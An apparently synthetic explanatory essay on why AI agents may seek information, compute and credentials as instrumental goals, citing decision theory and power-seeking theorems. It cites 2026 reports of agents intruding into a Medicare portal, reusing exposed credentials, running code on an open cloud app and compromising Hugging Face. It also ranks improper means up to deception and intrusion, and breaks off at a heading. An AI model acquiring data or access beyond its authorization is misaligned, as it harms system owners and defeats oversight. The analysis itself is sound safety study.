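# Information-seeking as an instrumental goal in AI agents, and the improper acquisition of data

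## Information, data and compute as means to an agent's goals

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions to reach a goal, often through tools such as a browser or a command line. Writers on AI safety have argued for years that such a system has reason to gather information and computing power whatever its goal, because both make success more likely. On this view, the system can adopt gathering them as a subgoal without being told to. The argument became a practical matter in 2026, when AI agents took data from systems they had no permission to enter.

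Suppose a user asks an agent how much a country's public health insurer spent on a certain class of medicines last year, but the public statistics page gives only a total for all medicines. The agent can look in older reports or a research paper, ask the user whether an estimate would do, write to the statistics office, or report that it did not find the figure. It could also try to get into the closed part of the statistics site. If it comes across an access key that an employee left in a public file, it could try the key on the insurer's database. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes a similar case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorized access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

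In this example, answering the question is the agent's final goal, meaning what it pursues for its own sake or the task someone has given it. Finding the spending table is an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues only because it helps with a further goal. Many instrumental goals are useful for only one kind of task (a table of drug spending doesn't help with booking a train). A convergent instrumental goal is one that helps with a very wide range of final goals. The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that attaining certain things raises an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. He discusses information under cognitive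 enhancement, where he says that agents will tend to value many kinds of it instrumentally.

Information is a fairly minor entry on the list of instrumental goals, and some lists leave it out. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) name self-improvement, the preservation of the agent and its goals, and resource acquisition as common instrumental goals, but don't list information separately. The case for including information therefore needs its own argument and can't rely on the acceptance of the better-known goals.

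Bostrom also warned against the term "basic drives", which Stephen Omohundro had used in earlier work on the subject, because he thought it suggested an inner urge of the kind people feel. Most people who file a tax return have good instrumental reasons to do it but no drive to do it. An agent can likewise seek data because it serves a goal, without having any urge to acquire it.

Theorists usually describe the choice among an agent's options by expected utility: the average value of an action's possible outcomes by the agent's own measure, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols,

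EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where a is an action, o an outcome, P the probability of that outcome given the action, and U its value to the agent. Say the agent's measure gives 1 to a correct answer and 0.4 to an honest report of failure, and a further search has a 30 percent chance of turning up the figure. Reporting failure at once is worth 0.4. Searching first is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, less whatever the search costs, so a cheap search is worth making. The sum has no term for permission unless U contains one. Agents built on language models do not carry a table of utilities around with them, and how well the formula describes them is itself in dispute. Its use is that it lets one state the argument exactly.

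### Four things an agent might be after

Information is what changes beliefs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, uses the standard measure of information gain, which is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. Entropy measures how spread out the beliefs are. If the agent thinks four spending figures are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. A report that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so the information gain is 1 bit.

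Data, such as a table, a log or a web page, carries information, but more data doesn't always give an agent more information. An agent gains nothing from reading the same report a second time. One line of text may answer its question when a gigabyte of other files contains nothing relevant.

Compute, meaning processing power and the time to use it, lets an agent extract more from data it already has. Suppose the agent holds a file of every prescription the insurer paid for. The file determines the total, but the agent does not know the total until it adds up the entries. Ordinary probability theory does not account for this situation because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. They mention a bet on the 50th digit of π by someone who has not calculated it. A short calculation would settle that bet without any measurement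 of the world. Compute and data can also partly substitute for each other, since the agent could instead look up the published digits of π. An agent short of one may therefore have reason to seek the other.

Credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder into a computer system. They are also data, but an agent researching drug spending would learn almost nothing about it from a key. Credentials are useful to the agent because of the access they give, which may be to records, compute or storage. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) describes a model that used other people's account credentials on at least four services to move and store data.

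### Curiosity as a goal of its own

An agent may also seek information because its designers rewarded it for doing so. This differs from instrumental information-seeking, although the resulting behavior can look similar.

The clearest example comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. A learner that only repeats actions that have already been rewarded may never find anything better, so designers add a bonus for novelty. *Asking for Knowledge* (2022) describes the count-based version, in which the program counts the agent's visits to each state of its environment and encourages it to gather more information from rarely visited states. A common formula for the bonus is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the strength. An agent in a maze would receive a bonus of β on its first visit to a room and β/10 on its hundredth.

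Designers usually add a curiosity bonus to help the agent with its tasks. In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016), simple heuristics related to information gain improved the agents' performance on particular tasks. But the trained agent receives its bonus for a new room whether or not anything in the room helps with the task, so its curiosity is built in rather than instrumental.

Laurent Orseau, a French AI theorist, took the idea to its limit by making learning an agent's final goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that has no external rewards and needs no teacher to set its tasks. Its goal is to explore its whole world optimally. In a MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), he said part of the appeal is that this agent avoids a trade-off ordinary reward learners face. They must keep choosing between the rewards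 they know about and the search for better ones, while searching is already this agent's goal. He also thought knowledge was unusually hard to fake. A reward learner that gains control of its own inputs can feed itself high rewards forever, but a knowledge-seeker learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself, because it already knows what they contain.

Orseau himself described a flaw in the 2011 design, which could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television screen forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which look for observations they cannot predict, from information-seeking agents, which look for observations they expect to change their beliefs about how their world works. If both agents know that a coin is fair, every toss is worth one bit to the entropy-seeking agent but nothing to the information-seeking agent,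 because the toss doesn't change its beliefs about the coin. If the information-seeking agent instead gives even odds to the coin being fair or two-headed, the first toss has an expected gain of about 0.31 bits, and the expected total from any number of tosses cannot exceed the one bit of uncertainty it started with. Once it knows which coin it has, further tosses are worth nothing to it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) showed that an agent built along these lines does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

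Neither definition distinguishes open records from sealed ones. A pure knowledge-seeker would value a sealed archive by what it expected to learn there. Permission would matter to it only if asking for permission, or going without it, changed how much it could learn.

The worry about instrumental information-seeking does not depend on anyone building an agent that values knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom says explicitly that an agent might not value knowledge this way, and that there is then no general reason to expect it to seek knowledge it cannot use. Under the formal definition of the value of information, information that will never affect a decision has no value to such an agent. In principle, we can therefore tell a curious agent from an instrumental one because the curious agent keeps looking after it has the answer it needs.

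In practice, it is harder to tell whether an agent seeks information as a means to a goal or for its own sake, because an agent often cannot predict which facts it will need. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests of how AI agents reason about themselves and their situation, includes one test in which the agent receives several questions about a Linux-based computer environment and must search the environment for the answers. In another, the agent may explore freely and is told only that questions will follow. Searching every directory looks like curiosity, but in the second test it is also the sensible way to prepare. Broad searching alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent seeks information for its own sake.

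### A scale of acquisition

Most information-seeking is harmless, and an agent that did none would be useless. Whether it is acceptable depends on how the agent obtains the data or compute. An agent's authorized scope is the systems, data and methods it has permission to use for a task. Improper acquisition means obtaining data or compute without authorization, by deception, or in breach of the task's limits. The table orders the possibilities, using the health statistic as the example.

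| Step | What the agent does | What makes it improper |
|---|---|---|
| Open data by ordinary means | Reads published reports | Nothing, unless the task ruled out that source |
| Open data by a forbidden route | Collects public tables in a way that the site's rules prohibit | Breach of the owner's rules or the task's limits; sometimes harm through the load on the site |
| Non-public data through an unguarded door | Opens an unpublished file that the office left reachable without a password | Missing authorization |
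| Other people's credentials | Logs in with an employee's exposed key | Missing authorization, and the system takes the agent for somebody else |
| Deception | Writes to the office posing as a ministry researcher | Deceit: the owner agrees on the strength of a false belief |
| Intrusion | Gets past the protections of a closed system | Missing authorization in the face of a barrier, and harm to the owner's security |

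Authorization can come from more than one party, and one party's permission does not replace another's. A user who tells the agent to get the figure "by any means" has widened the task's limits, but the user cannot authorize access to the insurer's database. Conversely, an agent taking a closed-book test may not use the answer key, even if it has been published for anyone to read.

An agent can obtain data improperly even when the data is public. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used government sites in unintended ways and sometimes against explicit usage policies, although the researchers identified no instance in which the agents gained non-public information. The number of requests can also matter. One request to a public page is ordinary reading, whereas the agents in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a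 UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) allegedly made their scans within three months. At some volume, requests start to place a real burden on the site's owner.

People disagree in good faith most often about resources left without access controls. The lack of controls does not amount to permission, but an agent that follows a link to an unpublished file may have no sign that the file is unpublished. Use of compute is easier to judge, because somebody else pays for it. In the case that ThaiCERT describes, a customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application open without authentication, and a model could run its own code there. That is hard to interpret as an offer of free processing to strangers.

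Using a credential found in a public file differs from entering an unprotected system because the credential belongs to someone. An agent that uses it acts under that person's name, and the system's owner has agreed to admit only the holder. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that OpenAI's models used publicly exposed credentials on four accounts at four services. Intrusion does not require posing as an account holder. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case of intrusion in July 2026, when it says the company's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

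The steps are ordered roughly by how much the agent has to override, rather than by how much damage it does. The Medicare case was an intrusion, but Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that what the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, with no evidence that it accessed patient records. An agent that copied patient records out of an unlocked folder would rank lower on the scale and do far more harm. The order of the last two steps is debatable, since deceiving a person may well be worse than defeating software.

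People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about whether the subgoal is general, or whether the argument for it barely applies to the agents that companies actually build. Even if the subgoal is general, it remains open whether seeking information tends to lead an agent to improper means, since reading, asking and admitting failure are usually available and often easier. Those who do expect improper acquisition disagree about whether to contain it through goals and training that leave the agent no motive, or through limits on what the agent can reach, whatever its goals.

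## The case that almost any goal gives a reason to seek information and compute

Computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) uses the example of a chess-playing robot to argue for a general subgoal. Winning at chess harms nobody, so any danger has to come from how the robot pursues that goal. Omohundro argues that unless its builders design it very carefully, the robot will resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

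Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The definition covers any goal and any kind of system, including neural networks and theorem provers. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins against good players. More processing power would let it examine more positions before each move, and records of an opponent's past games would help it choose an opening. Either would raise its expected number of wins. In his 2013 essay *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro adds money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors, and concludes that the chess goal motivates breaking into computers and robbing banks. Systems in general, he writes, will be motivated to acquire information through "trading, spying, breaking in, or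 through better sensors".

That list includes both lawful and unlawful means because the robot's utility function has no term for permission, so a stolen database of games is worth as much to the robot as one it bought. Omohundro makes the same point about murder, which the simple chess function gives no negative weight. The robot has a reason to get the games, but whether stealing them is its best option depends on the difficulty and risks of theft.

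Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts" it, so his claim is about default behavior. A chess robot that never steals because its builders gave it a strong aversion to theft would not be a counterexample. He recommends such measures, specifically giving systems cooperative goals and placing them within a legal structure like the one that restrains people.

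Omohundro draws on economics to explain why he expects AI systems to weigh outcomes by expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by their own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such patterns, and in the limit it behaves like a maximizer of expected utility. Bostrom accepts only part of this argument, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of removing them. The mathematical results below mostly assume a maximizer, so they may not apply to real agents if those agents don't resemble one.

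### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

Bostrom argues that information, like cognitive enhancement, tends to improve an agent's decisions and so makes the agent more likely to achieve its goals. He also lists substantial exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, so an agent may do better with less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

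Another exception is that some final goals include being ignorant of certain facts, as when a reader does not want to know how a novel ends. Ignorance can also be a strategic advantage when others can tell what an agent knows. For example, there is little point in threatening a bank clerk who is known not to have the safe's combination. Bostrom notes that the standard formal model excludes these cases because it assumes that agents are not transparent to one another and that knowledge has no value for its own sake.

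Bostrom argues that even a modest goal need not end an agent's search for information and resources. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can still use more resources to verify that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Say it is 99 percent sure, and each check would find and correct 99 percent of any remaining errors. The first check raises its probability of success by about 0.01, the second by about 0.0001, and later ones by ever smaller amounts that never reach zero. If the agent gives up nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it keeps checking. Having to give up even a tiny amount would stop it after a few rounds, so the argument depends on how little the agent must give up to get more information and resources.

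### Why free information never lowers expected utility

In a three-page note of 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave the standard proof that information is worth having. He was answering a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells. A bettor can work out the probability that a horse called Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey will ride, or given that fact and many others. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticizing, both figures are correct relative to their evidence, yet everyone would rather bet using the second. Good's explanation is that decisions based on more evidence have an expected payoff at least as high as those based on less.

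Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 100 if a certain ship has reached port and nothing if it has not. Option B is worth 60 either way. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely, so A is worth 50 on average. Without further information, the agent takes B and gets 60.

Now suppose the agent can find out for certain, without losing any utility, whether the ship has arrived. Half the time it learns that the ship is in, takes A and gets 100. The other half of the time it learns that the ship is still at sea, takes B and gets 60. Its expected utility is 80, so the value of the information is 20.

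Suppose instead that the agent can get a report that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the ship is in. After a report of arrival, A is worth 80, so the agent takes it. After a report of no arrival, A is worth only 20, so the agent takes B. The two reports are equally likely, so the agent expects 70, and the imperfect report is worth 10. The table splits each option's expected payoff by report. For instance, the entry 40 is a 0.5 chance that the ship is in, times a 0.8 chance of a correct report, times A's payoff of 100.

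| | Report of arrival | Report of no arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Option B | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Larger entry in each column | 40 | 30 | 70 |

An agent without the report has to choose a single row, and the better row adds up to 60. An agent with the report can choose a row separately in each column, which gives it 70.

The general proof does the same thing with more rows and columns. Let the agent choose among acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and let H₁, H₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. Write u(i, j) for the utility of act Aⱼ when Hᵢ is true. Before it acts, the agent can make a free observation whose possible results are E₁, E₂ and so on. The entry for act j and result k is then

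f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × u(i, j).

Dividing a column by the probability of its result gives the expected utility of each act once the agent knows that result. The act with the largest entry in a column is therefore the one that an informed agent would choose there. An informed agent gets the sum of the largest entries, an uninformed one gets the largest row total, and the theorem is that

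Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

To prove this, take the row with the largest total. The largest entry in each column is at least as big as that row's entry, so adding up the columns gives the inequality. Observing therefore cannot leave the agent worse off in expectation, because it can always ignore what it has observed and do what it would have done anyway.

The two sides are equal when one act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result. If the report about the ship were right only 55 percent of the time, a report of arrival would make A worth 55. The agent would take B regardless, so the report would be worth nothing. In this example, a report has value only if it is right more than 60 percent of the time.

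The case that information-seeking is a convergent goal comes from comparing agents with different stakes. A second agent, perhaps one that sells a substitute for the cargo, gets 100 from A if the ship is still at sea and nothing if it has arrived. Without information, it also takes B and gets 60. With perfect information, it gets 80 on average. Learning whether the ship has arrived is therefore worth 20 to both agents, although their stakes are opposite, and each would pay any price below 20 to find out. Someone who knew only that an agent was one of these two could still predict that it would try to find out about the ship. The prediction fails for a third agent that gets 100 from B, because it takes B whether or not the ship has arrived.

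Good's theorem assumes that the observation costs no money, takes no time, carries no risk, and leaves the world unchanged. It does not cover a buyer whose inquiries about the ship drive up the price of the cargo. The theorem also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the usual rule of probability and will act on them. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) partly relaxes these assumptions by extending the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a ship in fog.

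The theorem has been proved more than once. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), published sixty years after his death, contains an earlier proof, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Torsell also identifies a close forerunner from 1931 by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who asked people to imagine a playing card face down on a table. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13, but if the card has a mark on its back and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, anyone betting on it would want to know about the mark.

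Good also applied the theorem to evidence that an agent already has. He treated consulting a record of that evidence as an observation, which is worth making whenever it takes practically no effort. An agent with a large archive therefore has the same kind of reason to search its own archive as to look for new data.

### Goals drawn at random

An example with two agents who have opposite stakes does not establish a claim about "almost any goal". Making that phrase exact requires defining what it means to pick a goal without knowing anything about it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the most general definition so far in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney starts from a finite decision tree, a diagram in which some branchings are the agent's choices, others are chance events with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies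 what the agent does at each choice, and it produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome. The set of lotteries available to the agent at a point in the tree describes what it could still bring about from there.

The agent's final goal is a utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. It must be regular, meaning that it excludes no region of possible utility functions. And it must give probability zero to functions that value all outcomes equally, since a system with such a function effectively has no goals. These conditions represent an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals. Tarsney does not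 claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals.

He then defines three grades of convergence. Suppose some ranking places one position in the tree above another, and a random agent has to choose between them. The ranking is:

- weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one;
- strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher position;
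- absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher position with probability 1.

Each statement has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. When an agent is indifferent, it chooses at random.

Tarsney's Proposition 1 compares two positions where the set of lotteries available in one contains the set available in the other. Ranking the larger set at least as high is weakly convergent, because an agent can do anything from the larger set that it could do from the smaller one. The ranking is strictly convergent if the larger set contains at least one extra lottery. For any extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions. By regularity, there is a positive probability that a random agent has one of these utility functions. Since no agent strictly prefers the smaller set, a random agent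 is more likely to strictly prefer the larger set than the smaller one. The ranking is not absolutely convergent, because some agents' favorite lottery is already in the smaller set.

Proposition 2 covers the more demanding case in which the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction. An agent can improve on its best lottery from the smaller set by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. If the amount is small enough, the new lottery still belongs to the larger set. This works for every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes, so a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1.

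The distinction between these two propositions matters when getting the better position involves risk. Tarsney points out that when one set lies in the interior of the other, every such agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. Only some agents will accept a risk when the larger set merely contains the smaller one.

An agent that declines free information chooses one act, while an agent that accepts it chooses an act for each possible result. The agent that accepts can still choose the same act whatever the result, so it has access to every lottery that the uninformed agent had. Tarsney concludes that free information can never shrink the set of available lotteries. This parallels Good's point that an agent can ignore what it learns, but applies to agents with unknown goals.

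In general, the argument establishes weak convergence for free information, and strict convergence when the information makes at least one new lottery available. It would establish absolute convergence only if the information expanded the set of available lotteries in every direction, which free information often doesn't do.

The ship example shows the difference. The three outcomes are the large payment, no payment and the safe payment. A random utility function determines how an agent values them, so the agent might like the "large" payment least. Without information, the agent can choose an even chance of the large payment or nothing, the safe payment for certain, or a random mixture of these two options. Perfect information is strictly convergent here because it adds new lotteries to this set, such as an even chance of the large payment or the safe one.

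An agent that likes the safe payment best will take B regardless, though, and one that likes it least will take A. Only an agent that ranks the safe payment between the other two gains from knowing about the ship. By symmetry, ignoring exact ties, that is one random agent in three. The other two-thirds are indifferent to the free information and accept it half the time, so a random agent accepts it with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. If an agent must give up anything for the information, however little, only agents in the first third will ever do so.

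The convergence is modest for a single fact and a single choice, but it becomes stronger when a fact bears on many choices. Suppose the ship's arrival bears on five separate choices of this form, the agent's preferences in each are independent, and the payoffs add up. The chance that the fact is useless in all five is then (2/3)⁵, or about 13 percent. The argument is therefore more persuasive for broadly useful information, such as how the agent's environment works, than for any particular table or file.

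Tarsney is more tentative about compute. If having more of an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or compute makes an agent better at pursuing any end, then it extends the set of lotteries in every direction, and by Proposition 2 it is absolutely convergent. He calls the connection "a bit more tenuous", because supposing that a generic resource helps with every possible end requires considerable idealization. The argument would thus establish a stronger form of convergence for compute than for information, but it rests on a shakier premise. Part of the case for compute does not need that premise, because compute can help an agent extract more from evidence it already has, and he counts that gain as information. Even for information, he sees limits to how much one can predict, because real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

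### The value of computation

Good's theorem assumes, as ordinary probability theory does, that an agent already knows everything its beliefs imply, so it does not settle how much the agent should think. Computation also takes time, and delay is almost always a disadvantage. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald dealt with this by treating computations as actions. They valued a computation by how much it was likely to improve the agent's eventual choice, minus the loss caused by the delay.

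The agent with a stake in the ship's arrival might instead have a large file of radar recordings that settles the question but that it has not yet processed. Suppose one hour of processing gives an answer that is right 80 percent of the time, five hours give certainty, and each hour of delay reduces its payoff by 4. If the agent chooses at once, it gets 60. After one hour it expects 70 − 4 = 66. After five hours it expects 80 − 20 = 60, the same as if it had chosen at once. It should therefore stop after one hour, even though it will still be uncertain.

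On a machine ten times as fast, the full analysis takes half an hour and costs 2, so the agent expects 78 instead of 66. The faster machine is therefore worth 12 to it, and the same to the agent with the opposite stake. Compute is an instrumental goal for both agents for the same reason information was. Without the recordings, the machine would not help with this choice, so an agent that has acquired one of the two may find that the other has become more valuable.

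Extra computation also has no value when no further result could change what the agent does. A chess program that has found a forced checkmate gains nothing from searching longer in that game, but if it has many more games to play, it can use the spare processing time to prepare for the next one. Omohundro argues that an agent gains more from finding a more efficient algorithm early, because it does the work of discovery once and benefits for as long as it operates.

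An agent with a limited budget has to decide which resource it needs most. Omohundro proposes a "resource balance principle", under which the last unit of a resource given to each part of a system should add the same amount to expected utility. Suppose another hour of processing would add 0.02 expected wins if the chess robot spent it searching for moves, and 0.05 if the robot studied its opponent's games instead. The robot should shift time toward studying its opponent until the two figures are equal. Omohundro applies the same principle to sensors, memory and the effort a system puts into mathematical theorems. Such an agent would therefore seek whatever it is short of, and one that already has plenty of data might look only for processing power.

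Compute can limit an agent even when its goal requires no information about the outside world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recall AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that cares only about what happens in one small region. It could still use resources from everywhere else to build computers that calculate better ways of arranging that region. Both examples assume an extremely capable agent with no competing goals and easy access to matter. An agent with an ordinary task and budget is nowhere near these conditions.

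### Resources and open options

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the claim about resources into a set of theorems. Their model divides the universe into regions. In each region the agent takes one action at a time, and the available actions depend on the resources it has put there. Actions can use up resources or produce them. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities of each region's final state, and the agent carries out the best strategy its resources allow.

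The interesting regions are those the agent is indifferent to, where no final state is better for it than any other. One might expect the agent to leave such a region alone. The model says otherwise when the region contains what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a course of action that may tie up some resources but never reduces the agent's stock and at some point adds to it. Solar panels are their example, since they cost energy to build and later pay it back. The three main theorems are:

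1. If a cheap lunch in such a region is compatible with some optimal strategy, then there is also an optimal strategy that extracts resources from the region.
2. If the extracted resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds when the agent does care about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

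Suppose an agent can achieve a value of 60 with its own computers and 80 if it also uses the idle processors of a company whose systems it doesn't value at all. If using them ties up nothing the agent needs elsewhere, every optimal strategy involves taking the processors. This remains true if the agent values the state of the company's systems at 5 at most, because leaving them alone would then yield no more than 65. If that value could be as high as 25, leaving them alone could yield 85, and the theorem no longer applies. An agent may therefore give some weight to other people's systems and still take from them if that weight is too small.

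A toy universe made of bits illustrates the theorems. Each region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy, and it can spend that unit to change a 0 into a 1. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more. If one region counts for nothing, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as that region has cells, then every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If the region does count, the agent still interferes, leaving at most one cell there as a 0. In either case, people living in that region would lose out unless they happened to share the agent's goal.

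Agents in the model also trade and cooperate as long as that brings them more than taking the resources would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that always finds the best strategy, which they describe as tantamount to omniscience. They leave it to future work to show when an agent with limited reasoning ability would seek computing power or hard-to-calculate logical truths. The theorems therefore support the claim about compute only insofar as compute works like any other resource that makes new actions possible.

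A second group of theorems is about options instead of resources. Alexander Turner developed them with colleagues and collected them in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022). The theorems use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward that depends on the states it visits. Turner proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping the agent's options open and keeping the agent in operation.

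Part of the reason is that some choices leave more outcomes open than others. Suppose an agent in a corridor can take a left door, which leads to one room, or a right door, which leads to three. It will stay for good in whichever room it enters, and it cares only about where it ends up. If nothing is known about the rewards, each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the agent should take the right door for three-quarters of possible goals. With nine rooms behind the right door, the share rises to nine-tenths. Shutdown resembles the left door because it leaves only one possible future.

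The first of these theorems apply to agents that choose perfectly. Turner later extended them to many other decision procedures, provided they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their parameters can direct them toward different outcomes. He observes that useful ways of training AI systems often have this property. He also shows that as the power at stake increases, a larger proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking, as in the example with nine rooms.

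Neither group of theorems deals directly with information. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees its exact state and its optimal policy already accounts for how the world works, so it has nothing to find out. The theorems apply more naturally to credentials, because credentials give the agent access to more actions and states, which is what both models measure. The formal case for seeking credentials and compute therefore rests mainly on the theorems about resources and options, while the case for seeking facts rests on Good's theorem and Tarsney's extension of it to unknown goals.

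## The case that this predicts little about real agents

According to Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that meets the theorem's assumptions. Critics of instrumental convergence mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that it reveals much about what real agents will do, because real agents may not meet the assumptions, information is rarely free in practice, and an agent may not seek everything that would be useful to it.

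### When an agent would rather not know

Much of the information an agent could get is worthless to it. News of the ship, for example, is worthless to an agent that gets 100 from option B and takes it regardless. An agent on a simple errand often has little use for more information either. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own thinking or stockpile resources would only delay the milk.

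Even Sia needs to know where the store is and whether it is open, though. The example shows a limit on how much information an agent would seek, and that limit is lower for errands than for research, where the agent starts out not knowing the answer.

Some agents may turn down free, relevant information. Expected utility theory already allows for ordinary caution, since an agent can value a second gain of 50 less than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2010 that an agent that also gives extra weight to the worse results of a gamble can rationally refuse free evidence. In a simple version, the agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well, whereas an ordinary maximizer would multiply by the chance itself.

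Suppose this agent can have the free report about the ship that is right 80 percent of the time. If it hears that the ship is in, option A is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64 to it, so it will take A rather than the safe 60. Before it hears the report, it can see where that would lead. It would have a 10 percent chance of getting nothing because of a false report of arrival, a 50 percent chance of 60, and a 40 percent chance of 100. By its own measure, this plan is worth

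0.9² × 60 + 0.4² × 40 = 55.

Taking B without the report is worth 60, so the agent declines the report. An ordinary maximizer would value the same plan at 70 and accept.

This is a narrow exception to Good's theorem. With the squared weighting, the agent declines only reports that are right between about 77 and 87 percent of the time. A less accurate report wouldn't change its choice of B, and it prefers to see a more accurate one. It would also have no reason to decline the 80 percent report if it could commit in advance to taking B. This kind of caution therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to avoid information in general.

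Information can also do harm because of how other people react to it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public news can prevent people from sharing a risk. Suppose two merchants each have a ship at sea and know that one of the ships has sunk, but not which. The surviving cargo is worth 100. If both dislike risk, they will agree to split it, and each can count on 50. If the news arrives before they sign, the lucky merchant has no reason to share, so the prospect of early news leaves each with an even chance of 100 or nothing. If each merchant's utility is the square root of the money, this lowers their expected utility from about 7.1 to 5, and both would pay to delay the news.

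In 2008, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined when a rational agent would pay to avoid free information. Gallow gives an example in which an AI agent, Sia, wants only paperclips. Some people have studied Sia's program and correctly predicted whether it will hand over one paperclip at the end of a game. If they predicted that it would, they have already given it 100. Before making that final choice, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

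Suppose Sia chooses whichever action it would be happiest to learn that it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip is just a loss, so it refuses. The predictors will have foreseen this, so Sia gets nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over the paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it has received the 100. A Sia that can foresee these choices will therefore give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, since it still ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9.

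A Sia that could commit to a plan would do better. It would keep the 90, hear the prediction, hand over the one paperclip anyway, and end up with 99. A merchant could also do better by secretly learning which ship had sunk and signing the agreement only when the lost ship was his own. He would then get 75 on average instead of 50, at least until the other merchant became suspicious. The news hurts the merchants because it is public, so the example gives an agent as much reason to hide what it learns as to remain ignorant.

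### What information costs

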